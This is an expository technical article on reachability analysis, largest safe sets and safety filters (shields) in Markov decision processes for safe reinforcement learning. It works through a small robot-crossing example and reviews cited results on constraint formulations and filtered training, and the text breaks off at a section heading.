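# Reachability and Safe Sets as Safety Guarantees in Markov Decision Processes

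## What a safe set is and what a guarantee can promise

A safe set is a collection of states from which a controller can keep a system from failing for as long as it runs. The idea comes from control engineering and has become a common way to put limits on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Trying a dangerous action can wreck the machine, so the designer first computes which states are safe and then forbids every action that could lead out of them. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, list walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing among the uses of such methods.

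"Safe" may mean that failure is impossible or only that it is rare, and rarity must be measured over some unit, such as a step, a run, or a year of service. A designer who computes the correct safe set for one of these meanings may have proved nothing about safety in another sense.

### The model and a worked example

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner on a grid of floor tiles is an MDP if its current tile, battery level and action determine the probabilities of its next tile and battery level. Designers add a reward, which measures how well the task is going, and a failure set F, which contains the states that the agent must not enter. For a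 drone, F would contain every state in which it touches an obstacle.

Five states are enough for the calculations. In the crossing example, a robot works from a base beside a gap and earns one point each time it starts to cross.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Base | stay | Base |
| Base | go out | Edge |
| Edge | return | Base |
| Edge | cross | Ledge, and one point of reward |
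| Ledge | only one action | Base with probability 0.99, Slide with probability 0.01 |
| Slide | only one action | Base with probability 0.5, Crash with probability 0.5 |
| Crash | none that helps | Crash, permanently |

Crash is the only failure state. A crossing ends in Crash with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, and otherwise the robot gets home.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, like "at Edge, always return". A history-dependent policy also uses the past, like "cross once, then stay at Base for good". The robot is at Base both before and after crossing, so it has to remember whether it has crossed. A randomised policy chooses its action at random, for instance by tossing a coin at Edge.

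Whether an agent needs memory or randomness depends on its objective. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that an agent whose only aim is to avoid failure over a fixed number of steps gains nothing from either, because it can act optimally using just the current state and the step count. But when the agent also pursues another goal and must keep its overall chance of failure under a limit, the best policy may need memory and may even need randomness, as Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*.

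### From reachable states to safe sets

Reachability analysis studies where a system can go. The forward reachable set of a state contains every state the system can reach from it. For Base, that is all five states. The backward reachable set of F contains the states from which the system can reach failure, but "can" has two meanings when an agent chooses the actions. On a loose reading, failure only has to be possible under some choice of actions. The set then contains all five states. Even Base is included, because the robot can reach Crash from there if it chooses to go out and cross. On a strict reading, failure must remain possible whatever the agent does, so the set contains only Ledge, Slide and Crash.

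Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, calls the loose version maximal and the strict version minimal, and proves that only the minimal backward construction always determines whether a safe choice of actions exists. Mitchell's systems involve no chance, so in an MDP "reach" becomes "reach with positive probability". For example, suppose a point moves right at unit speed and can steer up or down at the same speed. It starts between x = 0 and x = 2, and an obstacle begins at x = 5. If the obstacle extends two units above and below the centre line, the point can always steer round it. If it extends four units, a point that starts on the centre line at x = 2 has only three units of time to climb four units, so it hits the obstacle. The minimal backward set gives the right answer in both cases. It includes a triangle in front of the obstacle,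 with its tip at x = 3 for the small obstacle and x = 1 for the large one, so it overlaps the starting region only when the obstacle is large.

The matching forward construction collects the points that the system must pass through, from somewhere in the starting region, however it steers. It can miss the collision entirely, because the system may be able to avoid any single point of the obstacle even when it cannot avoid the obstacle as a whole.

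A designer cannot tell from the failure set alone where danger begins. Slide is not a failure state, but a robot in Slide cannot affect whether it crashes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Position alone may not determine whether a state is safe either. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the example of a robot near a wall, whose safety depends on its velocity as well as its distance from the wall. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats finding where danger begins as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and extends it to chatbots, which should specify a microwave-safe bowl before anyone has picked the wrong one.

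A set Ω of states is controlled-invariant if every state s in Ω has at least one action a that is certain to keep the system in Ω, so that P(s′ ∈ Ω | s, a) = 1. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. {Base} is a safe set because the robot can stay there, and {Base, Edge} is also safe because the robot can return to Base from Edge. {Base, Edge, Ledge} is not controlled-invariant, because the only action at Ledge leads to Slide with probability 0.01. Adding Slide to the set doesn't fix this, because Slide leads to Crash half the time.

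So {Base, Edge} is the largest safe set, the set of all states from which some policy avoids the failure set forever with probability one. Removing the minimal backward reachable set from the state space leaves exactly this set, and a short algorithm finds it in any finite MDP. The size of a safe set matters in practice. As Hsu and colleagues remark, some safe set is usually easy to find, because a robot that never moves never collides, but customers may not want such a robot.

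A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if the action could take the system out of the safe set. In work on finite MDPs, it is usually called a shield. In the crossing example, the filter lets the robot stay at Base, go to Edge and return. When the robot proposes to cross, the filter substitutes "return", so the robot never earns a point. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it intervenes only when the proposed action could lead out of the largest safe set. A filter that confined the robot to Base would be just as safe and would also keep it from earning a point, but it would be less permissive, meaning that it would block harmless behaviour as well.

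### Four promises

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They differ mainly in which of four guarantees they express: no failure ever, a limit on failure over a whole run, a limit on failure at each step, or a limit on expected cost.

"No failure ever" means Pr(s_t ∉ F for all t) = 1, so the probability of failure is exactly zero. Oh and colleagues require this for safety-critical systems. The guarantee then depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If Ledge gave way once in a trillion crossings, the filter would still turn the robot back at Edge. For the same reason, Hsu and colleagues can equate this guarantee with a robust one, which must hold against every disturbance in a given range.

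Not every system can meet such a standard. Gaussian noise added at every step can push the state any distance with some small probability, so no bounded region is safe in this sense. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) accept in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that strict constraints may be infeasible or excessively conservative under uncertainty. Hsu and colleagues would accept a small failure probability for a vacuum cleaner but not for a driverless car because, they argue, statistical assessments tend to miss rare, extreme events. This is a good warning about the estimates but a weaker argument for zero risk, because a model that leaves out the rare event will also produce a faulty zero-risk guarantee, unless the designer has allowed for a wide range of disturbances.

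The natural relaxation is to limit risk over the whole run by requiring Pr(s_t ∈ F for some t) ≤ δ, where δ is the risk limit. Control theorists call this a joint or mission-wide chance constraint. With δ = 0.01 the robot may cross once, since crossing carries a risk of 0.005. The designer should expect an optimiser to use whatever risk the limit allows. In the simplest environment of *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a controller that was optimal under an ordinary whole-run limit had an average cost of 0.96 on failed runs and 16.38 on safe runs. Because failing lowered its cost, the controller actively caused failures. A controller optimised only for performance on safe runs had an average cost of 6.85 on failed runs and 16.23 on safe runs, about the same as before.

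Limiting the probability of failure at each step gives a much weaker guarantee than applying the same limit to the whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, regardless of what happened before, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a failure is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

One can also work backwards from a limit on the whole run's failure probability to per-step limits that guarantee it, using Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Keeping each step's failure probability below 0.00001 therefore keeps the failure probability over 1,000 steps below 0.01. The inequality doesn't require the steps to be independent, but the bound is crude. For the steps above, it gives an upper bound of 1, while the true failure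 probability is 0.63.

The phrase "at each step" can also mislead. Cordiano and colleagues describe a version that starts from the current state and requires the next state to be acceptable with high probability. In the crossing example, every action at Edge and Ledge satisfies this version, because neither state can lead directly to Crash. It first fails at Slide, where no action can satisfy it.

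Many reinforcement learning researchers limit expected cost instead. In a constrained MDP, each action in each state has a cost c, and the expected total must stay within a budget d: E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d. Very different patterns of damage can have the same expected cost. If one policy does 10 units of damage on every run, and another does 1,000 units on one run in a hundred and none on the rest, both have an expected cost of 10 and meet a budget of 10. Because the budget can still permit a rare catastrophe, Oh and colleagues reject constrained MDPs for safety-critical work.

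The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how the designer sets the costs. With non-negative costs, a positive cost for failure and a budget of zero, the limit rules out failure entirely, as Oh and colleagues note in a footnote. If the designer assigns a cost of one to the first entry into F and nothing afterwards, the expected total is the probability of failure. Cordiano and colleagues use this to rewrite a whole-run limit as a constrained MDP. If every step spent in F has a cost of one, the limit is stricter than a whole-run limit of the same size, as Wachi and colleagues show with Boole's inequality. For example, a robot that spends 20 steps in a forbidden zone on one run in a thousand has a failure probability of 0.001 but an expected count of 0.02. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that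 a suitable cost can imply a limit on failure probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

Discounting widens the gap. Many constrained MDPs multiply a cost incurred t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below one, so late failures add very little to the total. The table compares three policies in the crossing example, for a run that starts at Base and never ends, with γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for entering Crash.

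| Policy | Average points | Chance of ever crashing | Highest chance of entering Crash at any single step | Discounted expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross once, then stay at Base | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |
| Cross at every opportunity | 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

The robot that crosses at every opportunity is certain to crash eventually, yet it meets a per-step limit of 0.005 and a discounted budget of 0.15. A whole-run limit of 0.01 rules it out but allows the robot that crosses once. A ban on all failure allows only the robot that never crosses.

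### Horizon, return and training

The probability of failure also depends on how long a run lasts. It is about 5% over ten crossings and about 81% over 333 crossings (roughly 1,000 steps). Over an endless run in a finite MDP, the agent survives only if it eventually settles in a region it never leaves. A policy that keeps taking a fixed risk has no such region, so its survival probability is zero.

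A filter with a short horizon can also allow an action that leaves it no way to prevent failure later. Suppose a filter checks only whether failure is possible within the next two steps. At Edge it lets the robot cross, because Crash is three steps away (Ledge, Slide, Crash). Once the robot is on Ledge, Crash is two steps away, but only one action is available, so the filter has no alternative to choose. Predictive safety filters, which plan a short way ahead before they allow an action, avoid this problem by requiring the plan to end inside an invariant set, as Schoellig and colleagues explain. This requirement extends the guarantee to all later times.

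An agent can stay safe and still be unable to get back. If there were a pit beside Base in which the robot could sit forever, unharmed but stuck, the pit would belong to the largest safe set. A perfect filter would let the robot drive in, and the robot would never work again. Much reinforcement learning theory rules out such pits by assuming that every state is eventually reachable from every other. Wachi and colleagues note that this assumption fails in many applications. They credit Moldovan and Abbeel with a 2012 algorithm that drops it and requires returnability, the ability to get back to a known safe state from the current one. A designer who wants returnability has to specify it separately and say whether return must be certain or only likely, as it is from Ledge, where the robot gets home with probability 0.995.

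Guarantees also differ in when they start to apply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to satisfy the constraint only after learning has converged from algorithms that also satisfy it during training. The difference matters when training uses real hardware. A robot that had to learn the danger of crossing from its own crashes would wreck itself once per 200 crossings on average, and it would need several wrecks to get a decent estimate.

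Guarantees of safety throughout training differ in strength. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, every later policy in training meets the constraint up to an error term. The confidence in this result falls linearly with the number of updates. If the constraint limits the probability of failure to 1% per episode, 10,000 training episodes at that limit would produce about 100 failures. Oh and colleagues give a stronger guarantee that no failure occurs in any training episode if the filter is perfect. In their car simulations, a filter that tested a stopping manoeuvre before allowing an action had no violations in five training runs. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

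All of these guarantees depend on the model. Hsu and colleagues use "operational design domain", a term from the driverless-car industry, for the conditions under which a system has to work safely. The crossing robot's figure of 0.01 might hold on dry rock but not in rain.

After making these choices, the designer still has to enforce the guarantee, using a filter that checks the current state and proposed action against a list of safe states. The filter keeps no record of the robot's past actions or the risk it has already taken. Which of these guarantees can be enforced by knowing only the safe states?

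## Safe sets when no failure is allowed

A list of safe states is enough to guarantee that an agent never fails. When the risk limit is zero, an agent that has stayed inside the largest safe set has taken no risk and may take none later. There is therefore no need to track how much risk it has taken, and the actions it may take next depend only on its current state.

### Computing the set

In a finite MDP, a short procedure finds the largest safe set:

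1. Start with all the states outside the failure set F.
2. Delete every action that has any chance of leading out of the current set.
3. Delete every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure starts from X₀ = S \ F, where S is the set of all states. Round k + 1 keeps the states s in X_k that have an action a with P(s′ ∈ X_k | s, a) = 1. The crossing example takes four rounds.

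| Round | Set at the start of the round | Actions deleted | States deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base, Edge, Ledge, Slide | the only action at Slide | Slide |
| 2 | Base, Edge, Ledge | the only action at Ledge | Ledge |
| 3 | Base, Edge | "cross" at Edge | none |
| 4 | Base, Edge | none | none |

Ledge survives round 1 because its only action leads to Base or Slide, and Slide is still in the set. Round 2 removes Ledge because Slide is gone. Each round removes states or actions one step further back from Crash. In round 3, Edge loses "cross" but keeps "return", so it stays. The result is {Base, Edge}, with the actions "stay", "go out" and "return".

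The procedure has to stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one action, and a finite MDP has only finitely many.

Sweeping through the whole model in every round is wasteful, though. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview of the field, describes how to do the same computation by starting with the failure states and repeatedly adding states where every action has some chance of leading into the growing set. In the crossing example, this adds Slide and then Ledge. If a program stores which actions can lead to each state, it needs to examine each transition only once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the model. According to the overview, current methods can handle billions of states. Designers can also shrink a model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

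Safety here depends only on which transitions are possible, so the designer doesn't need to estimate their probabilities, which helps when data are scarce. The overview expresses this by turning the MDP into a two-player game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks any next state that the action makes possible. The largest safe set contains exactly the states from which the agent can win, so researchers also call it the winning region.

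Replacing chance with an opponent gives the right answer for avoiding failure, because any failure the opponent can force happens in a finite number of steps, and any finite sequence of possible transitions has a positive probability of happening by chance. The replacement doesn't work for reaching a goal. Suppose a robot keeps pushing at a door that opens with probability 0.5 on each attempt. It will eventually get through with probability one, but an opponent could keep the door shut forever. A designer who wants returnability as well as safety should therefore check what kind of return the task needs before discarding the probabilities.

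### Why the set is enough

Ω* denotes the set that remains, and A*(s) denotes the actions that remain at state s. A filter needs only Ω* and A*, because every policy that starts in Ω* and uses only the remaining actions is safe, and every policy that is safe with probability one uses only those actions.

To prove the first claim, suppose the agent is in Ω*. Every possible result of a remaining action lies in Ω*, because otherwise step 2 would have deleted the action. So the agent is still in Ω* after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. Ω* contains no failure state, so the agent never fails. The proof holds however the policy chooses among the remaining actions, so it covers policies with memory, randomised policies and half-trained neural networks.

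The proof of the second claim goes through the deleted states in order of deletion. Every action at a state deleted in round 1 has a positive probability of leading directly to F, so every policy has a positive probability of failing from there. Every action at a state deleted in round 2 has a positive probability of leading to F or to a state deleted in round 1, so every policy has a positive probability of failing from there too. If p is the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP, every policy that starts from a state deleted in round k fails within k steps with probability at least p^k. For Ledge, which was deleted in round 2, this bound is 0.01² = 0.0001. The true figure is 0.005, but any positive bound is enough for the proof.

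If a policy has some chance of choosing a deleted action at a moment it can reach, that action can lead out of Ω*, and from there failure has a positive probability. The policy is therefore not safe with probability one, which proves the second claim.

Counting rounds works for finite MDPs. Oh and colleagues prove both claims by contradiction for memoryless policies, in a setting that also includes continuous states. Suppose some policy were safe forever from a state outside the largest safe set. Then all the states from which that policy is safe would form a safe set, and adding them to the largest safe set would produce a larger one, which is impossible.

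### Classical shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought this construction into reinforcement learning as "shielding" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; published at AAAI 2018). They compute a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The abstraction is a simplified model that must allow everything the real environment can do.

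One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre flows out each second, and one to two litres flow in each second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The three-second rule depends on the past, so the method adds recent valve settings to the state. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres before the valve may close again.

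The tank example shows that a failure set can express more than "do not enter this place". Any rule whose violations can be detected after finitely many steps can be written as a set of forbidden states, if the designer adds the relevant history to the state. The learner may need this history too, because the argument that learning still converges assumes that the learner can observe both the environment's state and the shield's.

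Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The designer of a post-posed shield must also decide how the agent learns from a replaced action. The agent can receive a penalty for proposing it, or it can credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions under the second rule and might not stop even under the first.

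They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, given the abstraction. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking the action creates a risk that no later behaviour can remove. The real environment may be safer than this MDP.

In the experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, scores were about the same with and without the shield. For the water tank, both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

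*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) restates the classical result in terms of two properties. A shield has strong safety if it makes every policy safe, and strong permissiveness if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. The two claims above mean that the classical shield has both properties when the risk limit is zero. For every limit strictly between zero and one, however, there are MDPs in which no shield has both.

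### Whether filtering costs performance

Strong permissiveness concerns policies that are already safe, but a learning agent usually starts with an unsafe one. Many researchers have expected a filter to hinder such an agent. Oh and colleagues cite four papers from 2019 to 2023 for the view that hard safety constraints interfere with learning and limit an agent's final performance.

An agent that learned its policy without the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action while the filter keeps overriding it, a known problem called chattering. In the crossing example, such a robot would go to Edge, propose to cross, get sent back to Base, and repeat this forever. If each trip used battery, this robot would do worse than one that stayed at Base.

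Oh and colleagues show that the problem disappears in the long run if the agent trains with the filter in place. They start from a safety-critical MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with a failure set that the agent must have zero probability of ever entering. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the best one has the highest expected discounted reward, E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)].

Formally, the perfect filter is a function φ that takes a state in Ω* and a proposed action, and returns the action to carry out. It must satisfy two conditions:

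- φ(s, a) is in A*(s) for every proposed action a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A*(s).

In the crossing example, φ(Edge, cross) = return, and φ leaves every other action at Base and Edge alone.

The filtered MDP treats this filter as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω*, and the agent may still propose any action. The next state and the reward depend on the action the filter outputs: P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)). For the robot, "cross" now has the same effect as "return".

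The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever policies the learning algorithm uses. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP. Third, if a policy's value is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, then running that policy through the same filter in the original problem achieves a value within ε of the best safe policy's.

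The first part follows from the invariance of Ω*. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an MDP with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply as long as their conditions hold in the filtered MDP. One such condition is that the agent keeps trying all the relevant actions.

The third part rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. In the filtered MDP, the agent maximises over all proposals:

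V(s) = max over a in A of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

In the safety-critical MDP, it maximises over safe actions only:

V(s) = max over a in A*(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter returns only safe actions, and it can return any safe action because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. So both maximisations run over the same set of executed actions and have the same solution.

The proof uses both conditions on the filter. Suppose the robot also earned 0.1 points for inspecting the rim each time it returned from Edge. With γ = 0.99, a robot going back and forth between Base and Edge under the perfect filter would collect about 5 discounted points. Under the less permissive filter that confines it to Base, it would earn nothing, whatever learning algorithm it used.

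The theorem compares the filtered agent only with the best safe agent, so the safety requirement can still reduce reward. In the original crossing example, a robot that crosses at every opportunity collects about 28.6 discounted points before it crashes, while the best safe policy and the filtered agent both collect none. The safety requirement prevents the robot from doing its task at all, and the filter causes no further loss.

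A single filter can serve many tasks. The designer can change the reward and train a new policy without recomputing the filter, as long as the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same.

### How fast a filtered agent learns

A result about what training converges to does not show how long training takes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a carelessly added shield can slow exploration and make it less clear which action earned a reward. It recommends crediting the reward to the action the agent actually carried out.

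*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem that it calls action aliasing. Its filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a car can safely steer by at most 10 degrees, proposals of 11 and 40 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that 11 was the better proposal.

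Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, with building it into the policy as a final layer. They prove that the optimal values are the same under mild assumptions, but learning differs. When the filter is part of the policy, aliasing removes some directions from the gradient that the algorithm uses to improve the policy. When the filter is part of the environment, aliasing instead affects the agent's learned estimate of future reward, and it did less harm in their experiments. With suitable corrections, the policy version could match or beat the environment version.

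A common correction is to penalise the agent in proportion to how far the filter moved its action. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies, including tests on real quadrotors, in which this often worked better than a constant penalty or none. But penalties don't always help. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agents with penalties settled on worse paths, and the only agent to find the best path received no penalties and submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step.

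In principle, penalizing the agent for overridden proposals doesn't change the best achievable value, because the agent can always avoid the penalty by proposing the replacement action itself. The mixed results therefore reflect how well the algorithms learn and don't contradict the theorem.

### The car experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated three-wheeled car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to the line, and it must not cross the wall. Each observation has 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute an exact safe set on a grid.

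They therefore used two approximate filters. Both rely on a fallback policy that had learned to avoid collisions. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car comes almost to a standstill without a collision. Standing still is safe in these tasks because the obstacles don't move. The value filter instead uses a neural network's estimate of how safe the state is.

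For comparison, Oh and colleagues trained two agents without filters. One used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and its episodes ended whenever it broke a safety rule. The other used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps expected costs within a limit. The filtered agents also learned with SAC. They trained each method five times and compared the violations after 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task.

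Only the rollout filter had no violations, and the value filter had the next fewest in both tasks. CPO had the most in the Goal task, and SAC had the most in the Circle task.

The filters didn't reduce the final reward. In the Goal task, both filtered agents matched or exceeded the unfiltered ones, although CPO caught up when it trained for longer. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned considerably faster and ended with a higher reward than the others, even after CPO had trained to convergence. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving near the wall causes many crashes in this task, so the filter keeps the agent from wasting experience on them. The gain was smaller in the Goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

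These results are good evidence that filtering need not hurt learning. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, which compares the agent with the best safe policy. Nobody knows the best safe policy for these tasks, and a filtered agent can beat an unfiltered one without being optimal. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense either. The rollout filter, for example, may block a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time.

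The figure of zero violations also covers only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues trained the safety policy behind the filters separately for two million steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policies in the comparison. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real car the designer would also have to find a safe way to train the safety policy.

### Where the guarantee stops

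The guarantee can fail if the model omits a possible transition. Suppose an engineer watches 50 crossings, sees no slip and leaves the transition from Ledge to Slide out of the model. This can easily happen, since the chance of seeing no slip in 50 crossings is 0.99^50, or about 0.6. The procedure now deletes only Slide, and the filter lets the robot cross. If the robot crosses at every opportunity, it will eventually crash with probability one.

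Including a transition that can't happen does less damage than omitting one that can. It may shrink the safe set and block useful actions, but it never makes an unsafe action look safe, so a designer who is unsure about a transition should include it. For the same reason, Alshiekh and colleagues require an abstraction that covers everything the environment can do.

If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won in their construction, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The shield then permits every action from that point on, so a designer who uses this construction should add an alarm or an emergency stop for that case.

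The agent must also start inside the set. A robot that starts on Ledge already has a 0.005 probability of crashing, and no filter can change that. The perfect filter is undefined there because it has no safe action to return. A real system may end up outside the set because of a sensor fault or a modelling error, so the designer needs a separate rule for those states, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available.

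The theorem of Oh and colleagues requires the exact largest safe set. If the computed set is too large, the agent may fail. If it is a smaller safe set, the agent stays safe but may miss the best safe policy. Filters that only approximate the set can make both errors.

Removing a few doubtful states from the finished set as a precaution can leave the agent with no permitted action. If someone removed Base from {Base, Edge}, a robot at Edge could take neither of its actions, since "return" leads to Base and "cross" leads to Ledge. The right way to add a safety margin is to put the doubtful states into the failure set and run the procedure again. Here the procedure would delete Edge as well and return an empty set, so the designer would at least learn of the problem before the robot moves.

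Even a correct filter can be very restrictive, because it treats a one-in-a-million risk of failure the same as certain failure. Heck and colleagues measured how restrictive it was in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries. They tested greedy agents, which ignored safety, and timid agents, which had trained with rewards that favoured safe choices. The classical shield reduced the probability of failure to zero in every case, but the share of actions it allowed varied enormously.

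| Environment | Agent | Probability of failure without a shield | Share of actions the shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | greedy | 12.5% | 2% |
| Corridor | timid | 12.5% | 2% |
| Power management | greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Power management | timid | 6.3% | 98.1% |
| Drone delivery, first version | greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| Drone delivery, first version | timid | 1.4% | 55.4% |
| Drone delivery, second version | greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% |
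| Drone delivery, second version | timid | 1.6% | 98.7% |

The two timid drones were about equally safe before shielding, yet the shield blocked almost 45% of one drone's actions and about 1% of the other's. How much a classical shield interferes depends on how often the agent chooses actions that carry any risk at all, so the agent's overall risk is a poor guide to interference. The share of blocked actions also doesn't measure lost performance, since an agent that trains with the shield may find another way to do its task.

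The largest safe set can be empty. Suppose that whatever the robot does at Base, a gust of wind has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of throwing it onto Slide. The procedure deletes Slide first, then Base and Ledge, and finally Edge. No states are left, so no filter can guarantee that the robot will never fail.

If the safe set is empty, every policy eventually fails with probability one. In a finite MDP, this follows from the bound used in the proof above. If the procedure deletes all n non-failure states, every policy fails in any stretch of n steps with probability at least p^n. The probability of surviving m such stretches is therefore at most (1 − p^n)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

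Similar results hold for continuous states. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) shows, under suitable continuity conditions, that if no policy can guarantee that the process stays in any part of a bounded region, the process leaves the region with probability one under every policy. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems without a choice of actions, such as a machine whose controller is already fixed. It assumes that the random disturbances stay within a known range and can fall anywhere in it. Then the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains a set that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. Whether such a set exists depends only on the dynamics and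 the range of the disturbances, so engineers can look for one without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

However, "eventually" can be a long time. On the windy site, a robot that stays at Base crashes after about two million steps on average, which is nearly four years at one step a minute. An owner who plans to replace the robot after one year might well accept this risk, but the designer needs the probabilities to judge it, and the deletion procedure does not use them.

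## Computing failure probabilities when some risk is allowed

Once a designer accepts some risk, the transition probabilities matter. The designer then needs to compute the minimal failure probability m(s), which is the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever entering the failure set from state s.

### The equation and its smallest solution

The minimal failure probability satisfies a Bellman equation with no reward and no discounting:

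- m(s) = 1 if s is in F
- m(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′) otherwise

For each action, the second line averages the risk of the possible next states. It then takes the lowest of these averages. In the crossing example this gives:

- m(Crash) = 1
- m(Slide) = 0.5 m(Base) + 0.5 m(Crash)
- m(Ledge) = 0.99 m(Base) + 0.01 m(Slide)
- m(Edge) = min{m(Base), m(Ledge)}
- m(Base) = min{m(Base), m(Edge)}

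The robot can stay at Base forever, so m(Base) = 0. This gives m(Edge) = 0, m(Slide) = 0.5 and m(Ledge) = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

These equations have other solutions too. Because the robot can stay at Base, the last equation does little more than set the risk at Base equal to itself. Setting every value to 1 satisfies all five equations, and so does starting from m(Base) = 0.3. The correct solution is the smallest one, as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out.

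*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* connects the extra solutions to regions where some policy can stay forever. It proves that the solution is unique if, within some fixed number of steps, every policy has at least some fixed positive probability of leaving the region. A designer can therefore run the deletion procedure first, set m to 0 on the largest safe set Ω*, and solve only for the other states. No policy can guarantee that the system stays among those states, so in a finite MDP the solution is unique.

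### Which states meet a risk limit

The probabilistic safe set for a risk limit δ contains every state with m(s) ≤ δ. With a limit of 1%, it is {Base, Edge, Ledge}.

| Risk limit | Probabilistic safe set |
|---|---|
| below 0.005 | Base, Edge |
| from 0.005 to just below 0.5 | Base, Edge, Ledge |
| from 0.5 to just below 1 | Base, Edge, Ledge, Slide |

In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) call this the maximal probabilistic safe set and define it for a fixed number of steps. They also define a smaller set for each policy, made up of the states from which that policy meets the limit. If the robot runs forever and crosses at every opportunity, this smaller set is empty at every limit below 1, because the robot eventually crashes wherever it starts.

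If Ledge is in the probabilistic safe set, some policy meets the limit from there, but others may not. A filter that only keeps the robot in the set does not enforce the limit, because the robot can cross repeatedly.

### Over a fixed number of steps

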